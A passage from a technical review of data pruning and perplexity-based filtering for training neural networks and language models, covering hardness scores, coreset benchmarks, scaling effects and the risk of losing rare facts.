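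*D2ACE* (2026) draws on earlier studies that report the opposite pattern, in which predictions for noisy examples flip back and forth while truly hard examples stay misclassified for long periods. Its hardness score multiplies an example's loss by one minus a running average of how often the prediction flips. An example with a loss of 2 scores 2 if its prediction never flips and 1 if it flips half the time. *D2ACE* would therefore prioritise training on an image that a network gets wrong in every epoch, while the first account would treat that image as probably mislabelled. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) likewise notes that counts of forgetting events don't distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. A developer with a new dataset can't assume either pattern without checking some labels by hand.

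### Equal losses with different causes

In text, a token can have a low probability because the text is wrong, because many other words would fit, or because the model has not learned enough yet. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Norm Truncation*, show that a cut-off on the loss cannot distinguish these cases. They apply EL2N, the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, to single tokens during training and call it the error norm. The loss depends only on p_y, the probability that the model gives the actual token y, but the error norm also depends on how the model distributes the remaining probability. The table uses the paper's three sentences with made-up numbers, a vocabulary of 50 tokens and a p_y of 0.02 in each case. The remaining 0.98 is split equally among ten other tokens in the first sentence and among all 49 in the second, while "Annapolis" gets all of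 it in the third.

| Sentence and actual next word | Reason for the low probability | Loss | Error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I live in a … *house* | Many words fit | 3.91 | 1.03 |
| I am confused by the … *answer* | The model is barely trained | 3.91 | 0.99 |
| Capital of Maryland is … *Baltimore* | The text is wrong | 3.91 | 1.39 |

A loss cut-off of 3 removes all three tokens, while an error-norm cut-off of 1.2 removes only the third. This difference matters because the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1/p_y, so one wrong token with a tiny probability can cause a large, harmful update.

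The team tested the scores on translation from English into German, French, Italian and Spanish, removing 60 percent of the training sentences in different ways. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores the overlap with a reference translation. Training on all the data gave 34.4 points, and random removal gave 30.6. Removing the sentences with the highest loss gave 32.2, and removing those with the highest error norm gave 33.1. Removing those with the lowest error norm gave 31.2. Filtering out the most confusing sentences clearly beat random removal here, and with only 20 percent removed, the error-norm filter scored slightly higher than the full data.

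The error norm doesn't distinguish false statements from true ones that the model confidently rejects. If a model had wrongly learned that Baltimore is the capital of Maryland, a sentence correctly naming Annapolis would get the same score of 1.39. The filter helps if the model is right more often than the text in the cases where the model confidently disagrees with it. This is plausible for misaligned translations, but much less so for facts that are rare in the model's training data.

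### Active learning and self-paced learning

Researchers in two older traditions give opposite advice about confusing examples. Those who work on active learning seek them out, because they reason that labeling an example the model already predicts well adds little. People label each example only after it is selected, so a wrong label can't be the cause of its high uncertainty score.

Self-paced learning postpones confusing examples. In 2010, Kumar, Packer and Koller, in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, proposed it for models with hidden variables, such as an object detector that knows a picture contains a car but not where the car is. Training such a model can get stuck in a poor solution that no small change improves, and starting with easy examples makes this less likely. The method chooses the parameters w and a switch vᵢ, either 0 or 1, for each example, so as to minimise

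r(w) + Σᵢ vᵢ · fᵢ(w) − (1/K) · Σᵢ vᵢ

where fᵢ is the loss on example i and r is a penalty on extreme parameters. Switching an example on adds its loss and subtracts 1/K, so the method includes exactly those examples with a loss below 1/K. Each round divides K by 1.3, which raises the threshold by 30 percent. If the threshold starts at 0.5 and the losses don't change, an example with a loss of 1 enters after three rounds and one with a loss of 3 after seven.

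Training ends only when every example is included. On a task of finding short patterns in DNA, the method cut the average test error for one of five proteins from 35.4 to 30.8 percent, because the standard algorithm often got stuck on that protein. The two methods were nearly equal on the other four. These results support delaying difficult examples but not deleting them, as a developer would by stopping at an early threshold.

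### Where active learning fails

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets, the largest with a pool of 900,000 questions. The methods rarely beat random selection and sometimes did worse. The result hardly changed when the team varied the size of the initial labelled set from 5 to 50 percent of the pool, or when they built two small datasets with only 20 possible answers.

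To find out why, they mapped each dataset using the confidence and variability measures from dataset cartography. Between 25 and 30 percent of the examples had low confidence and low variability, far more than labelling errors could explain. The active learning methods picked these examples first and turned to easier ones only when few were left.

Karamcheti and colleagues call these examples collective outliers, meaning groups that differ from the rest of the data but resemble each other. Some questions asked the models to read a word on a car, which they could not do. Others needed several steps of reasoning or outside knowledge, such as what a symbol means. Still others had more than one good answer, like "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several objects. All 100 hard-to-learn questions that the team sampled at random belonged to such groups.

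When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. But drawing the map required training on labels for the entire pool, which a developer doing active learning doesn't have. The researchers present the experiment as a diagnosis and don't recommend deleting the questions.

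The result partly supports filters, because examples that a model can't learn waste a limited budget. But a question about the writing on a car can be clean and correct, and only models that can't read are unable to learn from it. A later model that can read would need such examples, but it won't have them if they were deleted from the dataset because an earlier scoring model couldn't learn them.

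### How the amount of data changes the best rule

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, explain much of the conflict between "keep the hard examples" and "keep the easy ones" by the amount of data. Their theory uses a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" with weights T labels each random input x as y = sign(T · x), and a "student" tries to recover the boundary from the labelled points. A partly trained student with weights J is the scoring model. It gives each example the margin

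m = y · (J · x)

A large margin means that the example is easy and far from the boundary, and a small one means that it is hard.

If the starting dataset is large relative to the number of parameters, keeping the hardest examples, those with the smallest margins, works much better than random pruning. If the dataset is small, keeping the hardest examples works worse than random pruning, and keeping the easiest works better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary runs, which a student with little data has to learn first. Hard examples determine its exact position, but a student that hasn't learned the rough position overfits them. The same switch appeared when a ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained on parts of CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N.

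The quality of the scoring model limits how much data a developer can usefully remove. If the directions of J and T differ by 10 degrees, cutting a very large dataset to less than 24 percent of its size does not reduce error further. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. On ImageNet, only a few existing scores matched full-data accuracy, even with 80 percent of the images kept. Every score also made the classes more unequal in size, which hurt accuracy until the team limited the imbalance.

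*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) extends the theory to training with ordinary loss functions. With N input dimensions and a much larger number P of examples, the best strategy for a linear classifier trained on squared error is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. For 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, that means keeping 80, or 0.2 percent. The test error is then proportional to N/P, compared with √(N/P) when training on everything. When data are scarce, it is best to keep an intermediate share of the data, made up of the easiest examples, if the scoring model is excellent, and to keep everything if the scoring model's direction is noticeably wrong.

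In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, and in the case where Dohmatob proves that 2N examples are best, every training label is correct, so a hard example can't be a mislabelled one. Real labels can be wrong, and an obvious horse labelled "donkey" would have a large negative margin and rank among the hardest examples. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) therefore also analyses a rule that measures difficulty and checks each label against an oracle, an idealised source of labels. An uncertainty filter has only the scoring model's own predictions to go on.

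### The 2026 benchmark

Image-pruning experiments between 2018 and 2023 mostly compared subsets of equal size and did not count the time spent choosing them. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, September 2026) is a benchmark that does count this time. It compares 11 methods of choosing a coreset, a subset meant to stand in for the full dataset, and two of these methods are forms of random sampling. The comparison took 1,674 runs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. Liu and Han also corrected nine errors in a widely used program for such comparisons. One error had lowered a standard method's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, so some older rankings are unreliable.

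The main test compared methods at eight time budgets on each of two datasets, with every method using its best tested combination of subset size and training length. A simple method won all 16 comparisons, either random sampling with balanced classes, a fresh random sample in each epoch, or training on all the data for fewer epochs. Scoring adds a large fixed amount of time because a model must process the full dataset before it can discard anything. On CIFAR-10, scoring alone took between 84 and 241 seconds, while the fastest random run finished in 63 seconds, including training.

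Selection time is only part of the explanation. Even ignoring it, small subsets of the hardest examples gave much lower accuracy than random subsets of the same size. Liu and Han used EL2N to select the hardest 5 percent of CIFAR-10 within each class, and the resulting network reached 14.98 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 10 percent. The worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.52 percent. On retinal scans with four classes, EL2N reached 27.65 percent, when guessing would give 25 percent. Random subsets of 5 percent came within a percentage point of full-data accuracy on the same scans.

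These tests understated how well the rule can work, because the scores came from networks trained for a single epoch. Even with scores from epoch 20, EL2N finished 26 to 30 points below random selection on CIFAR-10 subsets of 5 and 10 percent. The images it kept from ImageNet tended to lie far from the centre of their class. The best method for small subsets matched the average features of each class, which is closer to keeping a representative sample.

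Selecting hard examples worked much better when the subset was large. When at least half of the data remained, the rule that ranked first was frequently the one that keeps the images a network forgets most often. The differences between methods were small, though. With 70 percent of the data, most methods recovered over 90 percent of full-data accuracy on every natural-image dataset except the bird dataset. This fits Sorscher and colleagues' account, since a large subset still contains enough easy examples to teach the basics.

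The benchmark covers only image classifiers, and none of its 11 methods keeps just the examples the model is most certain about, so it does not directly measure what is lost with such a filter. It does show that random pruning is a hard baseline to beat, and that removing a dataset's ordinary examples can make it nearly useless for training.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

Some of the clearest evidence that training on hard examples helps language models comes from reinforcement learning. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) studies GRPO, a method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. If all the answers are right, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For all three models tested, training on the hardest problems was clearly ahead of training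 on the other selections less than a third of the way through the run, and the lead usually lasted.

The difference is also zero if every answer is wrong, so a problem can be too hard to be useful. This is why rules such as QUBRIC's set a minimum success rate. An occasional success is also some evidence that the problem is solvable and its reference answer is correct. A high perplexity score on a web page can't provide similar evidence.

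## Does filtering pretraining text by perplexity make language models better?

Filtering by perplexity can improve a language model, usually by a small amount. The rules that work best rarely keep the text with the lowest perplexity. The gain also depends on the corpus, and experiments with other kinds of filter suggest that it disappears when a developer has a lot of computing power and little data.

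### Low, middle and high perplexity

Later research builds on the comparison by Marion and colleagues. They started with 7.6 billion tokens of web text from May 2022, after simple rules had removed repetitive and toxic pages. They kept 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity ranking and trained a model of 124 million parameters on each subset. Every model trained on about 33 billion tokens in total, so a model given half the text made nearly nine passes over it, compared with 4.4 passes over the full text.

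The best result came from keeping the middle 50 percent of the text, ranked by perplexity under a reference model of 52 billion parameters. This lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97 percent compared with training on everything, and keeping the middle 30 percent lowered it by 0.80 percent. These gains are small, since 0.97 percent is about 0.01 in average loss per token. But the filter beat random pruning at every size, while EL2N and a score for memorised text did about as well as random pruning. With models of 1.5 billion parameters, the best filter lowered perplexity by 1.5 percent. Random pruning also did well at that scale and sometimes beat training on the full data.

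Filtering did the clearest harm in the study when it kept only the text that the reference model found most predictable, which made the poorest training set. The results were even worse when a large reference model picked the text than when a small one did, probably because a stronger model is better at finding text that offers little to learn.

Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) tested the same rule on far more data in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*. They compared 22 ways of selecting from C4, a cleaned web corpus of 184 billion tokens, and trained models of 60 million and 800 million parameters. They report results as an "effective model size", the size of a model that would do equally well if trained on the full corpus. For the larger model, training on a random tenth of the corpus gave an effective size of 713 million parameters, compared with 301 million for the tenth with the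 lowest perplexity. The random tenth also led to a higher question-answering score, 71.5 compared with 60.9, but the two results differed by less than a point on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

The low-perplexity filter kept questions without answers and pages that repeated common phrases. It rejected some informative pages on niche subjects, including one about an art installation in Manchester. The models in this experiment were encoder-decoders, which are less common now than the decoder-only models in the other studies here.

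If a model learns little from predictable text, a developer could remove that text first. Kim and Baek (2024) tested this on 3 billion tokens of C4 in *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models*. They also tried a score that adds the average rarity of a text's words to its average loss, so that texts with unusual terms are more likely to stay. The table gives the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter model on a separate news corpus. Lower is better, and the same model trained on unpruned data scored 90.2.

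| Share removed | Random | Most predictable first | Most predictable first, with credit for rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.4 | 86.9 | 83.8 |
| 50% | 97.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

The results for random removal are noisy enough that differences of a few points mean little. Perplexity was 99.9 with 30 percent removed and 93.7 with 40 percent. The direction still agrees with the larger studies, and giving extra credit to rare words is the opposite of what a filter against uncertainty does.

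### How the best rule changes with the corpus

Scoring a large corpus with a 52-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute. In experiments by Marion and colleagues, the best model trained on data filtered with a 52-billion-parameter model's scores had 2.2 percent lower perplexity than the best one trained on data filtered with a 124-million-parameter model's scores. This implies that filtering with the smaller scoring model did slightly worse than no filtering.

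Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, had more success with a small scoring model. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on one part of a corpus, scored the rest with it, and trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the text they kept. They judged the results by 33 question-answering tasks, with each accuracy adjusted for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

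A model that gets 40 percent of four-option questions right has an adjusted score of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20 percent.

The team used two corpora, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 sources, including code, legal text and scientific papers, and is about 16 percent general web text, while Dolma is about 81 percent web text. The best rule for each corpus kept half the data, but the two rules selected different perplexity ranges.

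| Corpus and model size | Half kept | Average score, unfiltered → filtered | Symbolic problems, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, 1 billion | Highest perplexity | 13.73 → 15.62 | 3.53 → 3.36 |
| Pile, 3 billion | Highest perplexity | 18.63 → 20.67 | 4.88 → 2.91 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | Middle | 13.84 → 15.35 | 3.58 → 3.44 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | Middle | 19.20 → 19.79 | 4.40 → 3.30 |

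The unfiltered models needed 1.14 to 1.45 times as many training steps to reach the same average score. The researchers chose these rules after trying several, which favours the filter somewhat, although the settings they found for smaller models also worked for larger ones. They warn that the best rule for one corpus can make a model worse when used on another.

Scores on symbolic problems fell in all four cases. Filtering raised the share of general web text in both corpora and lowered the share of technical text. In the Pile, the shares of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, papers from ArXiv and code from GitHub each fell by at least a factor of three. The Pile rule kept the text with the highest perplexity, so it presumably dropped this material because the scoring model could predict it easily. Code, for example, repeats many patterns. A perplexity filter can therefore shrink a whole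 subject by removing text the model is uncertain about or, as in the Pile, text it predicts well.

Some developers cut much less data. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes the training of a code-completion model, discards the lowest and highest 5 percent by perplexity from data used after pretraining. The developers reason that a model has already learned the easiest examples and that the hardest contain more errors. They scored and filtered the data separately for each family of base models.

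### Shifts in subject under other filters

Quality classifiers and simple rules also change the mix of subjects. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 million documents from each of several corpora into 26 subjects and measured the entropy of each corpus's subject mix. Raw web text had an entropy of 4.44 bits, as varied as about 22 equally common subjects. FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier selects for educational value, had 3.73 bits, or about 13 equally common subjects. Its three largest subjects made up 48.2 percent of the documents.

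Even a crude rule can remove specialised text. One common rule rejects pages whose ratio of alphabetic characters is below 0.8, which removes garbled pages but also those full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered that threshold to 0.26, relaxed or dropped several other rules, and exempted mathematics, science and code from all the rules. The share of documents that passed rose from 32.6 to 87.3 percent.

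CuraWeb went through further filtering, deduplication and sampling. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 48.1 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 44.3 percent for FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, the scores were 47.2 and 28.0 percent. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Nemotron-CC corpus was more varied than CuraWeb but averaged only 45.7 percent.

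### Imitating perplexity with word frequencies

The word-frequency filter by Seo and colleagues starts from Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of a token t in its context into two factors:

p(t | context) ∝ p(context | t) · p(t)

A language model has to estimate the first factor. The second is just how common the token is, which a computer can count. With f(t) as the token's share of the corpus, the method computes two numbers for a document of n tokens:

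μ = (1/n) · Σᵢ log f(tᵢ)

σ = standard deviation of f(t₁), …, f(tₙ)

It then discards the documents whose values are farthest from the corpus medians. This works because ordinary prose mixes very common words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer content words in fairly stable proportions. A page of unusual symbols has a very low μ, while a bare list of nouns has an unusual σ.

Filtering about 6 billion tokens this way took 15 minutes instead of 216 GPU hours. When each filter removed a tenth of a sample, nearly half of the documents that perplexity removed were also outliers by μ. The two filters can still give very different results. Neither μ nor σ depends on word order, so a sentence and a scrambled version of it get identical scores. A perplexity filter would distinguish them, but it can let repetitive junk through.

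The team trained models on half of a Dolma sample. Their perplexity filter removed the text with the highest and lowest scores. The table shows adjusted scores for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Filter | Average | World knowledge | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 5.52 | 13.22 |
| Perplexity | 8.22 | 9.98 | 7.91 |
| Word frequency | 9.20 | 9.53 | 11.13 |

Perplexity filtering raised the average score by more than two points but cut the symbolic score by 40 percent. On a corpus of mostly code, the same filter raised the average on symbolic tasks from 9.51 to 11.21, though it slightly lowered a smaller model's score. Filtering therefore seems to lower symbolic scores mainly when code is a small part of a mixed corpus.

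Word-frequency filtering also tends to remove kinds of text that make up a small share of the data. Seo and colleagues added Chinese text to an English corpus. When the Chinese text was 1 percent of the size of the English text, the filter classified nearly all of it as outliers. Above 20 percent, it rejected Chinese text about as often as random filtering would. The researchers consider removing the smaller amount an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from so few examples. But the filter could also remove other small bodies of text with unusual vocabularies, including text the model could have learned from.

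### Training without a filter

In May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reported that the best filter may be none at all if a developer has enough computation. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions:

- A stop-word rule, which requires at least two common English words, kept 50.4 percent of the tokens.
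- A rule against repetition kept 45.3 percent.
- An English-language classifier kept 28.2 percent.
- A reproduction of the RefinedWeb pipeline, which combines these three with similar filters, kept 13 percent.
- DCLM-Baseline, which adds the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier, kept 2.1 percent.

None of these filters uses a model's uncertainty about the text, so the results bear on perplexity filters only by analogy.

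The researchers trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, in many cases with repeated passes through the data. They measured the average loss on three collections of clean or educational text, which might have favoured the filtered versions. With little computation, training on the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. But for models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than training on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. For the smallest model, the unfiltered pool showed no sign of catching up with four of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens.

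DCLM-Baseline filtering was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens. The researchers then tested it with 100 million filtered tokens, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They then added junk to the pool, either made-up words with random letters or extra web documents with the words in random order. Both kinds hurt small models, but they hurt larger models less. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except when the scrambled text was eight times the size of the pool. In that case, the model was still improving when training stopped.

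Scrambled documents still show which words occur together. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France contains both "France" and "Paris". This experiment is also the closest the study comes to testing a perplexity filter, since text in random order has high perplexity under any competent language model and such a filter would remove it early. Predictions of the first word in a document got worse, because at that point the model has no context indicating whether the text is scrambled.

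### The projection to the full web archive

To predict what would happen with far more data, Mohri and colleagues measured how much training the unfiltered pool needs before it beats RefinedWeb. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass when the pool held 670 million tokens, three when it held 2 billion and ten when it held 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. For an 80-million-parameter model, the largest unfiltered pool never beat RefinedWeb.

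The team extended these trends to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both gave a crossing point near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run the paper cites.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes through the archive. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the archive, so the projection is a rough guide at best. The study also left out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and any training after pretraining.

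### When filtering pays

Filtering helps most when a developer has more text than they can train on. If they have enough computation for 20 billion tokens and a supply of 1,000 billion, they can discard half the supply and still have more than they need. If they have only 5 billion tokens, the model must already repeat text, and discarding any of it means more repetition. Ankner and colleagues found that filtering out half the data helped until the unfiltered model had to make two passes through its text and the filtered one four. On Dolma, training for five times as long also reduced the filter's gain from 1.51 to 0.84 points.

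Strict filters can leave too little text to train the largest models. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in the archive. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens. Four passes through the filtered text would provide only about 15 trillion, and further repetition adds little.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) criticises filters for using the same threshold regardless of the developer's computing budget. It proposes fitting a separate scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the amount of training, to each level of data quality. Developers would then use these laws to choose which levels to include for a given budget. As Mohri and colleagues note, that analysis favoured looser filters at large budgets, but it used models of images and text.

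Model size matters because a small model has to choose what to learn. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that can represent at most r independent patterns. If the data contain patterns of strength σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the lowest possible error is

Σ_{j>r} σⱼ² + noise

Suppose a useful pattern has strength 2 and a junk pattern has strength 3. A model with room for one pattern learns the junk, which leaves an error of 4 from not learning the useful pattern. Removing the junk solves the problem, but so does giving the model room for both patterns. The argument holds if the model can determine from the input which pattern applies.

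That assumption fails for false statements that look like true ones. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. For this case the paper derives the gain from filtering, measured as the reduction in loss on the correct answer:

gain = −log( P + (1 − P) · k_wrong / k_right )

P is the share of relevant training examples that give the correct answer, and k_wrong and k_right are the fractions of wrong and correct examples that the filter keeps. If 90 percent of the examples are correct, and the filter keeps 80 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.08. If the scoring model assigns low probability to the correct answers, and the filter therefore keeps only 20 percent of the correct examples and 80 percent of the wrong ones, the loss rises by 0.26. The formula applies to any filter,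 including one based on perplexity, and suggests that filtering helps little when most of the text is already correct.

Most web text relevant to a question may well be correct. In a small check of four academic subjects, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

### Why loss and benchmark scores disagree

In the experiments by Ankner and colleagues, filtering improved benchmark averages but made the models worse at predicting held-out text from the original corpus. Perplexity rose from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma, so they would have rejected both filters if they had measured only perplexity. Benchmark averages improved anyway because the filtered models learned a different mix of text, which happened to suit the benchmarks.

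Marion and colleagues, by contrast, found that filtering lowered perplexity on text from the original source. The two studies used different scoring models, corpora and amounts of repetition, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. Marion and colleagues also fine-tuned some of their models on six GLUE tasks. No filter gave the best score on all six, and even random pruning improved some scores.

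Either kind of average can hide a serious decline in one area. Suppose code makes up 10 percent of a test set. If filtering lowers the loss on other text from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises it on code from 1.00 to 1.30, the average loss still falls, from 2.80 to 2.785. A benchmark average hides a decline in coding in the same way when few of its questions involve code, and it doesn't measure skills that no question tests.

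## Does a language model lose rare facts when surprising text is removed?

Removing high-perplexity text may reduce a model's recall of rare facts, and an average score can hide the decline. Text about rare entities, meaning people, places, works and organisations that few documents mention, has higher perplexity than text about famous ones. Researchers have tested this on names and short descriptions. They have also tested, on full language models, that a model recalls a fact more reliably the more often it appears in training. The filter would therefore do the most harm to recall of rare facts, because it would remove a larger share of their few appearances. This last step is an inference, and the benefit of removing junk text could offset the loss.

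### The perplexity of rare entities

*TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It uses entities from Wikidata, a database of statements about each entity, such as a person's place of birth. Well-known entities like London and Google have many statements. The team counted an entity as rare if it had few statements for its category and a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Spanish and Italian. In all six models they tested, which had 3 to 12 billion parameters, the names of rare entities had higher perplexity than those of well-known ones, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

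The models also wrote short descriptions from the Wikidata statements. The table gives the average perplexity of those descriptions.

| Model | Rare entities | Well-known entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 183 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 139 | 88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 102 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 135 | 74 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,725 | 3,488 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 456 | 797 |

Five of the six models fit the first step, with perplexity 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for rare entities. Gemma-3-12B shows the opposite.

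The effect may be weaker for a filter because it scores whole web pages. One rare name hardly changes the perplexity of a long page, and once the name has appeared, a model can often predict it when it recurs. A short biography of an obscure person may even have low perplexity if its sentences follow a familiar pattern. Nobody appears to have published the share of pages about rare entities that a perplexity filter keeps.

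Some research can't show that rare facts are surprising to a model, because it defines rarity by low probability. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), for example, counts a statement as long-tail if a pretrained model gives it a lower likelihood than similar statements. The paper does show that such statements are harder for models to judge, since GPT-4 was 21 percent worse at identifying incorrect statements among them than among common ones.

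### Recall and the number of exposures

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each quiz question, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

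The counts overstate how often a fact appears. In a manual check of 300 matching documents, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents.

To test for a causal link, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document that matched any of a sample of questions, about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents. It fell little on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. A filter therefore puts at risk the facts that appear often enough for the model to learn them from the full corpus, but not from the part that the filter keeps.

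Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got more precise figures by training models on biographies of imaginary people and measuring the stored knowledge in bits. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities, for example, carries about 16 bits. Models could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

A model may need to see a fact several times before it starts to learn it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on similar biographies. The models quickly learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common, then stopped improving for a long time before they began to link facts to individuals. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, probably because a model needs several biographies of one person to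 detect that the details belong to that person.

When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the models learned facts about rare people more slowly. With short training runs or very many people, models trained on an uneven mix knew more facts in total. A filter that shifts training towards famous entities could therefore increase the number of facts a model knows while reducing its knowledge of rare ones.

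Frequency also affects how models use what they have learned. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, small models tended to choose whichever entity the training text mentioned more often. This bias weakened but never disappeared. Making the frequencies more even reduced the bias and sped up learning. A filter that removes rare entities makes the frequencies more uneven.

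Frequent facts can also crowd out rare ones. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus in which "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. The paper's tests suggest that models store some facts that they fail to give when asked. Qwen3-4B answered only 13 percent of questions correctly on PopQA, a quiz with many rare facts, but the right answer was among its most probable candidates for 32 percent. Further training on facts raised its accuracy to 30 percent. The same method lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy from 24 to 13 percent, so further training on facts after pretraining does not reliably restore lost ones.

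### How a filter changes the number of exposures

Suppose 20 documents state a fact about an obscure person, and a filter keeps half of all text but only 20 percent of the text about rare entities. On average, the filter would leave four of the 20 documents, while randomly removing half the corpus would leave ten. More generally, if n documents state a fact and each remains with probability k, independently of the others, the expected number left is n · k and the chance that none is left is (1 − k)ⁿ.

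| Documents stating the fact | Expected number left: random pruning | Expected number left: filter | Chance that none is left: random pruning | Chance that none is left: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3% | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | under 0.001% | 1.2% |

Assuming independence understates the risk of losing the fact, because all 20 documents contain the same unusual name and are likely to get similar scores. In the extreme case, the filter keeps either all of them or none. The expected number left is still four, but the chance of losing the fact from the training data is 80 percent.

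Repeating the remaining text doesn't close the gap between random pruning and filtering. If the number of training tokens stays fixed, the model reads the remaining half of the corpus twice, so it sees the fact 20 times after random pruning and eight times after filtering. Zucchet and colleagues stress that varied wording helps a model learn a fact and not just a particular sentence, so repeated documents are also less useful than new ones.

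Based on BLOOM-176B's trend, accuracy would be about 4 percentage points lower with 40 percent as many documents as random pruning leaves. This is a rough estimate, because the trend is a correlation and the 20 percent keep rate is hypothetical.

Many entities are rare enough for such a loss to matter. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the English named entities in a large subset of Wikidata appear in Dolma, the web-heavy corpus described earlier. About two thirds appear fewer than 1,000 times, and only about 5 percent appear more than 100,000 times. Any single fact about an entity appears less often than the entity's name.

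The team also found that recall depends on which entity comes first. One model recognised that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. A filter that keeps pages about Diego and drops pages about Raul would presumably worsen this imbalance.

There is little evidence about which rare subjects filters remove. For the CuraWeb corpus, Li and colleagues used a model to judge quality, and this step removed 24.8 percent of the documents. It cut reference pages much more than average but barely affected niche subjects such as religion and clothing. Most rejected documents had garbled or broken text. This was not a perplexity filter, but the result suggests that filtering may not affect every rare subject equally. The effect also depends on whether a filter keeps high-perplexity or low-perplexity text. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity,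 as Ankner and colleagues did on the Pile, should favour rare entities.

### Feldman's long-tail theory

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a theoretical reason why ignoring rare examples costs accuracy. The theory concerns classification, and the argument has five steps:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species in many settings. A few subpopulations are common and most are rare.
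2. A learning algorithm often can't classify a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example from it.
3. A dataset of n examples includes many subpopulations that appear exactly once.
4. Some of these make up about 1/n of all data, so learning their one example improves accuracy on future cases. Others are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again. A single example gives no way to tell which is which.
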